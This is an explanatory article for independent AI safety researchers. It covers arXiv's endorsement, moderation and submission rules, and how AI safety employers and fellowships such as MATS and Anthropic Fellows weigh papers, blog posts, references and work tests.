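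According to the letter, arXiv replied that "we cannot make exceptions" and that it keeps no list of potential endorsers beyond the information on its site, then closed the ticket without responding to the proposal. The researcher argues that, because Cornell ran arXiv at the time, this breached a US law against disability discrimination by institutions that receive federal funding. The letter doesn't mention a ruling from any court or agency. arXiv has since left Cornell, which would complicate a similar claim about its current conduct.

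arXiv's general defence is that endorsement costs far less than peer review and so helps keep the site free for everyone. It concedes that the system may be imperfect, and points out that people who can't get endorsed may still post papers on their own websites or submit them to journals. For someone who mainly wants to be read, this is a reasonable answer. Google Scholar can still index the paper, and the letter's author used Zenodo, a public repository. It is less satisfactory for someone who needs a credential, because employers are more likely to recognise arXiv than a personal website.

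The critics are right that connections matter. arXiv first suggests asking someone you know, and a PhD student has such a person in their department. A self-taught researcher in a town without a university may be just as able but know nobody who can endorse them. arXiv did a great deal to open up physics to outsiders by giving everyone access to the papers, though new authors still need a contact to add their own. Sigurðsson remembers that in the 1980s, institutes mailed paper preprints only to their friends, because copies and postage cost money. As a graduate student, he sat in a hallway waiting for a professor to throw them out.

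The provisional route would be fairer, and part of it already exists, since moderators look more closely at new authors. But arXiv would have to find people to assess every paper whose author had failed to persuade a single endorser, and many of those papers would presumably be bad. With submissions doubling in two years and volunteers doing most of the moderation, it is understandable that arXiv hasn't tried this for everyone. A small trial would be more realistic, for example one limited to authors who already have a paper accepted at a workshop with public reviews, so that moderators had evidence other than personal connections.

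## What can stop a preprint after endorsement?

An endorsement lets a researcher submit to a subject area, but moderators still decide whether each paper goes on arXiv. They can accept it, hold it for a closer look, move it to another category or refuse it. Since October 2025, arXiv has introduced three rules that can keep out papers it would previously have accepted.

### Holds, moves and refusals

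arXiv puts a paper on hold if it has a technical problem or if moderators want more time with it. Authors can avoid most technical holds. *Why is my submission on Hold?* tells them to check that the references appear correctly, that readers can copy text from the PDF, and that the pages have no line numbers. Conference templates often print line numbers in the version for reviewers, so someone who uploads the same PDF they sent to a workshop may cause a hold by accident.

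Good papers could be delayed by "days or weeks", according to a statement from Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council (reported by Gault, 2026). In 2025 arXiv told authors that it usually resolved holds within 48 hours, which now looks optimistic. It doesn't send regular updates on held papers. An applicant who wants an arXiv link on a CV should probably submit the paper at least a month before the application deadline.

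Moderators may also reclassify a paper. An alignment paper submitted under machine learning might end up under computers and society, where fewer people who train models would see it in the daily listings. The author can appeal after the paper is public, but if the appeal succeeds, arXiv doesn't announce the paper again in its new category. Looking up where similar papers appeared can therefore help an author choose a category.

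arXiv may decline course projects, research proposals and papers that need significant revision, and it expects a fairly neutral tone. These standards exclude much of what people post on alignment forums, where research agendas are common and authors often publish half-finished arguments to get help with them. Publication elsewhere doesn't guarantee that arXiv will accept a paper.

In the best-known refusal in alignment, arXiv twice turned down Neel Nanda's post on grokking. Nanda had changed both the format and the argument by the time arXiv accepted the paper, so it's hard to say which change mattered. But the case shows that arXiv can refuse a version of work that specialists later value.

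Authors can rarely tell from a refusal letter what went wrong. Hahn (2026), in *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, describes a refusal for lacking "sufficient original or substantive scholarly research", a phrase that moderators have also used in letters to other authors. Hahn objects that publication decisions are a poor guide to quality, and would rather let authors post their work and let the field judge it. arXiv's standard letter has suggested asking colleagues for feedback or submitting to a journal. An independent researcher may have no colleagues to ask, though people who commented on the forum post can sometimes give feedback instead.

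An author who disagrees with a refusal can appeal through arXiv's support portal. According to *Appealing a moderation decision*, the author has to attach the PDF, describe the research in detail and explain why it belongs in the chosen category. Only authors can appeal, so a mentor who isn't a co-author can't do it for them. Most appeals take up to two weeks. arXiv gives no detailed feedback on the result and allows no second appeal. A section chair will look at procedural complaints, but chairs very rarely overrule a moderator on content.

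Researchers get only one appeal, so it makes sense to spend a few days on it. If moderators refused the Turkish probe paper, for example, the researcher could point to the baseline and the native speaker's check of the translations as evidence of original research. Sometimes arXiv won't consider an appeal until a conventional journal has accepted the paper.

A refusal can also affect later papers, because arXiv warns people whose work it has delayed or declined to expect closer scrutiny next time. It may also require some authors to publish in conventional journals first. A newcomer who submits a rushed draft therefore risks more than a few days' delay.

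### Position papers and surveys

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced that computer-science review articles (surveys of existing work) and position papers must pass peer review at a journal or conference before submission. arXiv complained that many of the surveys it received were "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to the technology news site 404 Media. Surveys and position papers need no experiments, so they are probably the easiest papers to produce with a language model.

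arXiv said in the announcement that workshop review is generally less rigorous than traditional peer review and "is not enough" for position papers and surveys. The two position papers and the survey accepted by the ICLR 2026 safety workshop would therefore still have needed acceptance by a journal or conference before arXiv would consider them.

The rule affects conceptual alignment researchers far more than experimental ones. A paper reporting that a probe fails on Turkish prompts presents new results, so its author can submit it without prior review. An essay arguing that probes are the wrong way to detect deception is a position paper even if its argument is original, so the rule applies to it.

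In 2022, arXiv accepted Rice and Manheim's paper on highly reliable agent designs, which organises existing arguments, adds some new ones and reports no experiments. Today a moderator would probably class it as a review or position paper and ask for proof of peer review. Manheim's compromise of posting on arXiv without peer review therefore still works for experimental papers, but mostly not for papers like this one.

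Some theoretical work is harder to classify. A paper that proves a theorem about when an agent will let people switch it off has a new result, but one that explains why existing theorems should worry AI developers may not. Many papers on agent foundations do some of both, and the moderator decides how to classify them. It helps to put the formal result in the title or abstract, where a moderator screening papers quickly will see it. This is better than adding a token experiment to an essay, which takes time, and reviewers elsewhere will notice that the experiment doesn't support the argument.

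Changing category is unlikely to help. The rule applies only to computer science, but none of arXiv's eight subject areas is philosophy. An author who tried statistics instead would need a new endorsement, and moderators might move the paper back to computer science.

ICML's position-paper track is probably the most direct way to satisfy the rule, since the main conference reviews those papers. Publishing in a journal would also satisfy it. Either way, the author already has a better credential than the preprint by the time it appears, and arXiv only adds a free copy that people can find.

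arXiv had a real problem with surveys, but the rule has costs. When submissions double in two years, a good survey becomes more useful, and newcomers are often willing to write one. People at universities also have other places to post. The Stanford Digital Repository responded by inviting Stanford authors to deposit their reviews and position papers there and get a DOI, a permanent identifier for citing a document, immediately. An unaffiliated author has to use a public repository instead.

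### The one-year ban

In May 2026, Dietterich announced a one-year arXiv ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can submit them to arXiv. 404 Media reported his examples of "incontrovertible evidence" that authors hadn't checked the output, which include invented references, a chatbot's offer to make further changes, and a note telling the author to replace made-up numbers in a table with real ones. He argued that if authors miss something like that, readers can't trust anything else in the paper.

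arXiv still permits AI assistance. Authors have to report significant use of text-generating AI in the paper, can't list a model as an author, and are each responsible for everything in it. That last condition matters in a team. If one of four people on a mentoring project asks a model for related work and pastes in a reference that doesn't exist, the other three may be at risk too. Checking thirty references takes perhaps two hours, and every co-author has a reason to make sure somebody does it.

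The second part of the penalty is worse for an independent researcher than the first. A professor who publishes regularly at conferences can keep posting those papers after the year is up, but someone who uses arXiv because they have no such publications may be unable to post anything for much longer. Dietterich didn't define a reputable venue, but given arXiv's view of workshop review, a workshop probably wouldn't qualify. *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* (CERN Courier, 2026) reports that authors can typically submit freely again after three peer-reviewed papers, which could easily take a beginner several years.

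Research-integrity specialists welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on so many papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The ban also depends on authors being careless. Someone who deletes the chatbot's remarks and checks the references can still submit a paper that a model wrote entirely, and Google's research agent produced papers with no invented references. But the high standard of proof protects honest people, because banning authors for prose that merely sounds machine-written would catch many who used a model to correct their English.

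The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop was more lenient than arXiv with fabricated citations. It rejected the papers, but their authors could presumably try another workshop the next month. Submitting the same manuscript to arXiv could get its author banned for a year, so anyone planning to submit to both should check the references before the first submission.

### Two submissions a month

arXiv's newest rule, which took effect on 1 October 2026, limits each person to two submissions per calendar month. Each person may also have only three active submissions at once, a limit that dates from 2024, according to 闻 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. Previously, moderators decided whether to restrict people who submitted unusually often.

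闻 also explains how arXiv counts submissions:

- The two submissions cover all of arXiv, so an author can't send two to machine learning and two more to statistics.
- Refused papers count, because moderators have already spent time on them.
- Papers that the submitter withdraws before arXiv announces them don't count.
- Only the person who submits the paper uses up a place, so co-authors keep theirs.
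- arXiv makes no exceptions for conference deadlines.

Few independent researchers will ever finish three papers in a month. Rice and Manheim's conversion alone took over 100 hours. The monthly limit is more likely to affect someone who corrects a refused paper and resubmits it. If Nanda's two attempts with the grokking post had fallen in the same month, they would have used up that month's allowance, and a third would have had to wait. Someone who notices a serious mistake shortly after submitting should withdraw the paper at once, which carries no penalty. Once arXiv has announced a paper, it becomes part of the permanent record.

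The limit also makes it harder to rely on an endorsed co-author, because submitting a joint paper now uses half of their monthly allowance. A mentor with three teams finishing in May could submit only two of their papers before June. If one member of each team gets endorsed early, the teams can submit for themselves.

### Why arXiv is limiting submissions

arXiv has grown steadily since 1991, but the recent growth is much faster. Monthly submissions took eight years to double before 2024 and then almost doubled again in two.

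| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

In September 2026 arXiv also received more than one support ticket for every five submissions. The artificial intelligence category, where many alignment papers are posted, grew more than sixfold in two years, while other categories roughly doubled.

More of the papers are also bad. Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, told Data & Society that refusals had climbed since 2023, when language models became widely used. His son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe, and it produced an abstract, a complete LaTeX paper with figures, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. When arXiv announced the limit, it complained of thin papers, single studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written text.

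Boboris defends the limit as a "stopgap". Before AI, a person could write only so many papers, and moderators could easily spot anyone far above the usual rate. arXiv no longer knows what a reasonable rate is, and wants time to work that out and improve its tools. Dietterich argues from fairness, saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time, which delays everyone else.

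Prachee Avasthi (2026), a biologist who promotes preprints, gives the fullest case against the limit in *arXiv Is Killing Itself So AI Doesn't Have To*. She argues that arXiv has tied how much science it publishes to how many hours its volunteers have. If a small group causes the trouble, she says, arXiv should restrict that group. Under the limit, a company that sells fake papers can rotate the people who submit them, while a lab that finishes three real papers at once has to hold one back. She adds that counting refused papers toward the limit discourages people from submitting unusual work.

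Avasthi would rather have arXiv use AI to check submissions. Authors would attach their data, code and version histories, and software would test whether the statistics can be reproduced and whether the methods support the claims. Well-documented papers would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a person to review them.

She is right that the limit is crude. Her proposal would suit the researcher with the Turkish probe, who can attach prompts, activations and code. It would help conceptual authors less, since they have no data to attach and would presumably end up in the slow queue. arXiv would also have to build the software first, so a temporary limit seems reasonable if the alternative is weeks of delay for everybody. For most independent researchers, a shorter queue is worth more than a third submission each month. The rule hurts them most by counting refused papers, because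 newcomers are the most likely to misjudge what arXiv accepts.

It isn't clear that the limit has shortened the queue. In October, the limit's first month, submissions rose to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September. Monthly submissions had first passed 30,000 in March, which implies average growth of about 5% a month until September, so October's increase was close to the existing trend.

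With a limit of two submissions each, 42,152 submissions must have come from at least 21,076 people, so a handful of extremely prolific submitters can no longer account for most of the volume. Some co-authors may have started taking turns to submit, and more people may be submitting. Total submissions are a poor measure of the limit's success, because moderators could be coping better even with more papers overall if they now see fewer bad ones from the same people. Waiting times would be a more direct measure, but one month of data would still be too little to judge by.

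### Where else to put the paper

A refused author can still publish the work, and the best place depends on whether they need a citable copy or a reviewer's judgement.

| Place | Who reviews it | How others cite it | In Google Scholar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public OpenReview page for a workshop paper | Workshop reviewers | By workshop and conference | Usually |
| Zenodo or OSF | Nobody | By DOI | Possibly |
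| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) | Reviewers and an editor | As a journal article | Yes |
| Philosophy or policy journal | Usually referees and an editor | As a journal article | Yes |
| Forum post alone | Nobody formally; commenters afterwards | As a web page | Rarely |

A workshop paper with a public OpenReview page is a good substitute for a preprint. Anyone can read it, and if the organisers also publish the reviews, employers can see what specialists thought. This is especially useful for position papers, because workshop acceptance doesn't qualify them for arXiv. Organisers decide whether to make papers public, so researchers with conceptual work should ask before they submit.

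**Public repositories.** Zenodo, which CERN runs, and OSF, a site for sharing research materials and preprints, let people upload papers without an endorsement. Each paper gets a date and a DOI, which do most of what an arXiv identifier does for citation. But readers learn nothing about a paper's quality from the upload, and machine-learning researchers are less likely to come across it than a paper in arXiv's daily listings, so the author may need to send people the link.

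Specialised repositories also restrict what they accept. SocArXiv, which publishes social-science papers, stopped taking most papers on AI topics for 90 days while it wrote a policy. The pause covered tests of AI models and theories about AI's future, which would have included most alignment writing. Cohen (2026) says the policy that followed was meant to keep out AI "slop" without taking too much time on each paper. SocArXiv may suit an empirical study of how people use AI, but the Turkish probe was a poor fit even before the pause.

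TMLR is probably the best journal for the probe. Its reviewers focus on whether the evidence supports the claims, which suits a narrow finding. Acceptance is also a stronger credential than a preprint. TMLR has an annual quota, though, so it isn't a place for solo authors to try out rough drafts.

A researcher with a conceptual paper can try philosophy or policy journals, which don't expect experiments, but this is likely to take a while. Editors rejected two economists' paper on transformative AI seven times before any journal sent it to reviewers, and one editor's only objection was that the topic was out of scope. Unaffiliated researchers may do no better. If a journal accepts the paper, the researcher can go back to arXiv with the proof of peer review that arXiv asks for.

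Leaving the work on a forum takes no extra time and may bring the most useful comments, but forum moderators can also reject it. LessWrong's moderators have refused new users' posts that mostly just link to a paper on an open repository, because in their experience such papers tend to be crank theories or AI-generated speculation. In 2026 they gave this reason for rejecting a link to an essay on alignment, and also cited a ban on work that a language model had written or edited. Someone who uploads a paper to Zenodo after arXiv refuses it is therefore better off posting the full argument on the forum in their own words, with the link at the end.

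## How much weight do employers give papers compared with blog posts?

Few employers in AI safety have publicly compared papers with blog posts. In surveys, adverts and application forms, they mostly list the two together as evidence that someone can do research. Their decisions seem to depend more on work tests and on the views of people who have worked with the applicant.

### What employers say

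For the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Conor Barnes and Benjamin Todd surveyed 38 people who run organisations working on the safe development of advanced AI. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that these leaders strongly urged applicants to work in public, for example through projects, blogs, posts, comments, videos and useful tools. Papers aren't among the examples, but that doesn't mean the leaders think little of them. Barnes doesn't rank the outputs, and the survey also covered chiefs of staff and policy staff, who would rarely need a machine-learning paper.

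Barnes explains that employers want to know whether someone can do the work and is proactive, energetic and reasonable. A forum post shows most of this as well as a paper does. It may be better evidence that someone is reasonable, because employers can read the author's replies to critics in the comments. Several respondents also thought a short course or fellowship could give talented people enough background to be hired, except for technical research jobs, the kind most alignment researchers want.

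BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, spoke to hiring managers at more than ten organisations for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. According to the article, they wanted people who could lead work independently and had a strong record, based either on years of experience or on "a few impressive projects". The article mentions publications only in its profile of a research lead, who should be a recognised expert, and one workshop paper wouldn't give anyone that standing. The profiles are a rough guide at best, because they are composites of what several organisations said and BlueDot uses the article to promote its own course.

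The nearest thing to a ranking comes from MATS, which interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It concluded that organisations learn much more about someone from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews "or even publications". The interviewees had too few senior people to supervise beginners, so a bad hire would set them back a lot. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because professors praise all their students.

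MATS ranks publications below references, a conclusion it describes as a synthesis of impressions. The ranking suits an organisation that offers mentors twelve weeks with each fellow, but it is still plausible, because a colleague who has watched someone work for three months knows whether they needed constant help, and a reader can't learn that from a paper or a post. However, the ranking leaves open how publications compare with blog posts.

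Nathan Lambert, who leads research on open language models at the nonprofit Ai2, argues in Interconnects' *Thoughts on the job market in the age of LLMs* that one excellent blog post can show rare understanding, while one post of AI-generated "slop" will end an application. Lambert sees being a middle author on too many papers as a small but clear negative signal in a junior researcher, and would rather see depth in one area. A student with a minor part in five workshop papers might therefore impress Lambert less than someone with a single good post. This is one person's view, and Ai2's language-model team isn't an alignment group.

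Research is also only part of what safety organisations hire for. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026), a study on the EA Forum, counted the skills that 80,000 Hours attached to jobs on its board between March 2023 and March 2026. Research was among the main skills for 43% of postings overall, 37% at frontier laboratories, 47% at nonprofits and 54% at the UK AI Security Institute. Information security was more common than research at the laboratories, at 49%. Research appeared in under 9% of postings for leadership posts of all kinds.

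These labels describe skills, which a researcher can acquire without submitting a paper, so the study can't show how many employers wanted publications. But research wasn't among the main skills for more than half of the jobs, and a paper on probes probably wouldn't have helped much with those.

There are also few openings for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 public vacancies at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, or about four, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had an explicitly senior title. The true number was probably higher because organisations fill some posts without advertising them, but newcomers are unlikely to hear about those. A fellowship is therefore the realistic first target for many independent researchers.

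### What adverts and application forms ask for

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the most direct advice about blog posts. On its careers page as of November 2026, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it tells applicants to put interesting independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source contributions at the top of their résumé. The research could be a preprint, but it doesn't have to be a paper. About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no previous machine-learning experience, but about half have PhDs, so an applicant whose best evidence is a blog post will be competing with many people who have published.

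Anthropic treats papers as a bonus in its job adverts. In an advert for an alignment role, it asks for significant engineering experience and some involvement in empirical AI research, and says strong candidates may also have written papers. For a research role fine-tuning models, it asks for a master's degree, a PhD or equivalent experience, along with a record of implementing machine-learning research. Published work in machine learning or alignment is again optional.

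An optional paper can still determine who gets an interview if most applicants meet the basic requirements. But someone without a paper can meet the implementation requirement by releasing working code. For the Turkish probe, a repository that reproduces the main result could be more relevant to that requirement than the four-page workshop paper.

Fellowships make fewer demands.

| Opening | Papers | Other evidence |
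|---|---|---|
| Anthropic alignment role | Optional | Engineering experience and some empirical research |
| Anthropic research role | Optional | A relevant degree or equivalent experience, and implemented research |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 cohorts | Not on the list | Technical background and Python; open-source work is a bonus |
| Anthropic Fellows, January 2027 | Not needed | Ability to carry out research |
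| MATS | One form of evidence among several | Blog posts, open-source projects and references |
| SPAR | Previous research is an advantage | Replications for technical projects, writing samples or a blog for policy |

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research for four months, supervised by Anthropic staff. In its call for the January 2027 cohort, Anthropic says applicants don't need a PhD, machine-learning experience or published papers. In *How to get into MATS*, MATS lists publications, blog posts and open-source projects side by side as evidence that someone can learn quickly and produce results. But MATS selects only 4–7% of applicants, so a beginner may have to compete with people who have all three.

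SPAR suggests that technical applicants do independent research, starting by replicating a published paper. It suggests that policy applicants collect writing samples, perhaps by starting a blog. An unaffiliated author can do either without an endorser, a reviewer or a conference ticket.

MATS included funders in its interviews, so its finding about trusted references may also apply to grants, though it doesn't report funders' answers separately. Legal requirements can matter more than papers, blog posts or references. Anthropic couldn't sponsor visas for fellows in its 2026 cohorts, so a strong paper couldn't help an applicant who didn't already have permission to work in the US, the UK or Canada.

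### From application form to interview

Employers usually first see a paper or post listed on a CV or application form, which they read quickly. People involved in hiring for AI safety have given estimates ranging from 30 seconds to about five minutes per CV. One reviewer of MATS applications expects to look properly at only one or two projects, even if an applicant lists seven, and advises applicants to link to an unpublished draft instead of writing "available on request".

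At MATS, software now does much of the early sorting. MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's own selection data, describes how this worked for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model screened the initial forms, and software then scored the remaining applicants against set criteria. On the empirical track, the formula was:

total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills.

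MATS first multiplied each applicant's research score by 1.0 if their experience was directly relevant to the chosen projects, 0.85 if it was adjacent, or 0.60 if it was distant. Suppose two applicants to an interpretability mentor each earn 4 points for research, on an invented scale. After this step, the one who studied probes still has 4 points, while the one who studied audio compression has 2.4. A relevant forum project could therefore be worth more than a better-reviewed paper on another topic.

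Only the applicants with the highest total scores, about 600 people, reached mentors. It makes sense to state the main finding in the application, since a grading program or a busy reviewer may not open the link.

A work test gives applicants a task like those in the job, so the employer can see how they work instead of relying on earlier results. One MATS mentor, who has set a ten-hour task, called the difference between what it and a CV reveal "night and day". The mentor accepts many people whose CVs look mediocre and turns down others whose CVs look impressive.

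Nanda chooses MATS fellows in much the same way. In the 2025 round, applicants spent about 12 hours (20 at most) on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two more on a summary. Nanda told them in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* not to rush the write-up, because communication counted. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications* (2025), about 32 people then went on to five weeks of paid research, and about eight of those to the main twelve-week programme. Nanda had seen weeks of their work before making the final choice, so an old workshop paper could have added little.

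Data from a different MATS test also support this. In the summer 2026 round, 393 applicants assessed an imaginary research project as a test of research taste, meaning judgement about which research is worth doing and how to do it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* (2026) compares each applicant's result with whether any mentor then put them on a list of people they wanted.

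| Result | Applicants | Average score | Listed by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The test scores had almost no correlation with the totals from the written applications (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement), so someone with a strong application was about as likely as anyone else to do badly on the test. Part of the reason is that an earlier cut had already removed the weakest applications, which makes any correlation smaller. The comparison also shows whom mentors chose, but not whether they chose well.

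In the wider MATS analysis, scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, predicted who got into three earlier cohorts but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. For winter 2027, MATS still gave some applicants a three-to-five-hour coding assessment, though this may have been a different test.

A paper or post can't replace a work test, but the project behind it is good practice for one. Someone who has already chosen baselines for a probe and looked for reasons to distrust the result will find it easier to do the same in a 12-hour test.

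In interviews, the paper or post gives the candidate and interviewer something to discuss. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* (2024) describes the interviews of a candidate for MATS's summer 2024 programme, who had invitations from twelve mentors and offers from five. Most interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes. The mentors were most interested in the candidate's work on a benchmark for removing dangerous knowledge from models, and on tests of how well AI systems act autonomously. They asked much less about a survey paper on AI deception. The candidate concluded that experiments close to a mentor's interests mattered far more than other experience.

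One person's interviews can't establish that for everybody, and the benchmark was also a research output, so the contrast is mainly between subjects and kinds of work. Still, the interviews suggest that an interviewer may be uninterested in a paper just because it is about something else. The same candidate regretted studying the mentors' old papers so closely, since the interviews were more often about new research ideas. An applicant with the Turkish result should therefore be ready to propose the next experiment.

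Interviews also let an employer ask the kind of basic questions that some TMLR authors could not answer. Anthropic, for example, can ask them in the research discussion of its Fellows process, whether the project appeared at a workshop or on LessWrong.

MATS asks for the names of two referees on its first form but contacts them only if the applicant gets further. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it sends referees its own form, so they don't have to write a letter. This makes their answers easier to compare, which is what the hiring managers MATS interviewed wanted.

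The type of referee was strongly linked to success in the summer 2026 round. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* (2026) reports that mentors listed 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2% of those who didn't. For machine-learning academics as referees, the figures were 11.3% and 7.1%. But people with a referee in AI safety have usually already worked in the field, so their experience may explain much of the gap.

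It is less clear that such referees identify people who will do better research. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) looked at 86 fellows from an earlier cohort. Mentors rated those with a referee in AI safety 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the others 7.31. Once the analysis controlled for the scores from MATS's application reviewers, the referee's workplace added nothing to the prediction. However, the analysis recorded only where the referee worked, and a hiring manager who phones a trusted colleague learns much more than that.

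Publishing may help an unaffiliated researcher most by producing references. MATS advises people to publish blog posts partly to "cultivate strong references". A paper often requires closer collaboration than a post, and a co-author who watched the researcher handle a failed experiment can describe it to an employer. Someone who commented on a forum post knows much less about how the researcher works. For getting a job, a shared project with an experienced colleague is probably better than a solo workshop paper, even if the project ends in a blog post.

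### Employers who can judge the work themselves

Workshop acceptance adds little information for an employer who has the knowledge and time to judge the research directly. Many of the people who choose fellows at MATS and Anthropic are active researchers, which probably explains why both organisations are willing to consider blog posts.

Someone who ran hiring rounds at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave the example of two applicants for an interpretability job. Both have a decent background in machine learning and interesting ideas, but one has also finished a three-month interpretability project, with public code and a report. The employer can be much more confident about that applicant because the project shows skill, persistence and interest in the subject. This reasoning applies whether or not the report was peer-reviewed.

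Specialists also differ in how much weight they give research. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) compared applicants' scores with mentors' choices in different areas. With other scores held constant, applicants whose research score was one standard deviation higher (roughly the difference between an average applicant and one at the 84th percentile) had more than twice the odds of being listed by an interpretability mentor. Their odds were about 28% higher with mentors working on AI control and oversight, and about 11% higher with those testing for dangerous capabilities. The samples are small and the research score includes more than publications, but a paper would probably still help the researcher with the Turkish probe more in applications to interpretability teams than to teams in the other two areas.

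Expertise doesn't help employers much if they don't have time to use it. The MATS mentor who set the ten-hour task has also screened many CVs, and thinks it is easy to be "overly credentialist" when screening, meaning too impressed by familiar names. An expert with 200 applications may therefore notice "NeurIPS" before noticing what the paper found, as a recruiter who has never trained a model might. The same expert might ignore the venue completely when only ten candidates are left.

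Readers outside the field, such as a general recruiter at a large company or a funder whose programme covers many sciences, have a better reason to rely on venue names, because they can't easily check anything else. A LessWrong link may mean nothing to them. They can at least infer from a workshop acceptance that somebody with relevant knowledge read the paper, although they may give it too much credit if they don't know how workshops differ from the main track.

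Applicants can serve both kinds of reader with a CV entry that names the workshop, gives the result in one sentence, and links to the code and the forum discussion.

### What happened to people who published

MATS says that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Anthropic reports that over 35% of its past fellows later joined the company to work full-time on safety. In an earlier advert for its 2026 cohorts, Anthropic said that over 40% had received full-time offers. The difference doesn't necessarily show a decline, because some people turn down offers.

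Many of these people also published during their fellowships, but their papers may not have got them the jobs. Anthropic's staff had supervised each fellow for four months. They knew how the fellow responded to bad results and how much help the project had needed, so they could have learned little from the finished paper. Over 65% of fellows published and only a little over 35% joined Anthropic, so at least about 30% published without joining, though some of those went to other safety organisations.

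After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS mentors predicted that 77% of their scholars could produce a paper for a top conference, but only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team. These predictions may have been too high or too low. The scholars named their publication record and funding as the biggest remaining obstacles to a career in the field. They may have been right that a paper would help, or they may have named publications because that gap was the easiest to notice.

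Comparing people who published with people who didn't would still be misleading. In an invented example, 50 of 100 fellows are excellent and 50 are average. Of the excellent fellows, 80% publish and 60% get jobs. Of the average ones, 40% publish and 20% get jobs. Employers in this example never look at the papers, so publishing has no effect on anyone's chances.

| | Number | Get jobs | Share with jobs |
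|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 60 | 28 | 47% |
| Didn't publish | 40 | 12 | 30% |

Published fellows do much better at getting hired because excellent fellows are more likely both to publish and to get hired. Their papers made no difference. A researcher could measure the effect of a paper by sending employers applications that were identical except that half, chosen at random, described the project as a workshop paper and the other half as a forum post. With enough applications, a difference in interview invitations would come from the label.

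MATS has studied a related question, whether information in applications predicts how fellows perform. Its *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) found that everything measured at the application stage explained about 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three cohorts, and that no single item was a strong predictor in all three. The wider analysis still recommends keeping the score for publication record because it was the most consistent signal. The clearest evidence for that is the score's link with later publishing, which matters more to an employer who mainly wants papers than to one who wants a good colleague.

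These figures cover only people MATS admitted. If MATS accepts applicants with weak publication records only when they are outstanding in some other way, publications will look less useful among its fellows than they were among all applicants.

Individual cases at least show that blog posts can get people noticed. In Interconnects, Lambert describes two recent hires at Ai2 who didn't come through the careers page. Lambert knew of one from their blogs and online reputation. The other sent a well-written email with good blog posts close to Lambert's interests, and had also contributed to open-source language models. Several organisations contacted the Apollo recruiter about jobs or projects, and almost all of them mentioned a public blog post.

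The recruiter was also doing a PhD in machine learning around that time, and one of Lambert's hires had the open-source work as well as the posts, so neither case shows that blog posts alone got someone hired. Stories like these also leave out people who wrote good posts and heard nothing. But they do show that a post can reach an employer who hasn't advertised a job, which acceptance rates and placement figures can't show. A workshop paper can do this too if the author meets someone at the poster session.

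### Whether AI has changed employers' minds

Anthropic's advice to applicants has barely changed since AI systems became able to draft whole papers. In the July 2025 version of its careers page, *Join the team*, Anthropic told applicants to put independent research, an insightful blog post or substantial open-source work at the top of their résumé, as "direct evidence of ability". Its advice was almost the same sixteen months later. This could mean that Anthropic still trusts such work, that it relies on interviews to catch people who didn't do the work themselves, or that nobody has thought to rewrite the page.

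Lambert is more worried about AI-written posts, but still believes that good writing stands out. That belief may become harder to defend as models improve. A language model can now write a competent post as easily as a competent paper, so neither format has an obvious advantage. A post with a long comment thread may be a slightly better credential because the author had to answer unexpected questions in public, although employers can't be certain who wrote the replies.

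Programmes have reacted more strongly to AI-written application forms. MATS forbids applicants to use language models in their applications unless a particular test or form allows it. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* (2026) reports that in the summer 2026 round, the Pangram detector flagged at least one answer from 37% of the applicants whose text it checked. On one question that nearly everyone answered, mentors later listed 5.1% of those with flagged answers and 9.7% of those whose answers looked human-written. Some flags were probably mistakes, and it's unclear from the analysis whether reviewers penalised the style or these applicants were weaker anyway.

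Employers who reject every AI-polished application may lose good people. *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, a study of hiring outside AI safety, found that about 60% of applicants relied on AI-generated text in their essays. Human screeners rated these applications lower than an algorithm did, although they weren't instructed to. Letting the algorithm make the screening decisions alone raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, or 73%. When screeners used the algorithm as an assistant, hiring success didn't improve, because they often overruled it.

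Work tests have the same weakness as papers if applicants do them at home. The 24 people flagged for misusing AI on MATS's research-taste test scored an average of 64.2, almost the same as the group that exceeded expectations. Mentors listed only three of them, so the flags seem to have worked, but anyone who hid their AI use better would be in one of the other groups. Nanda instead gives applicants advice on how to use language models in the research task. This is closer to how researchers now work, and it tests whether applicants can direct a model and notice its mistakes.

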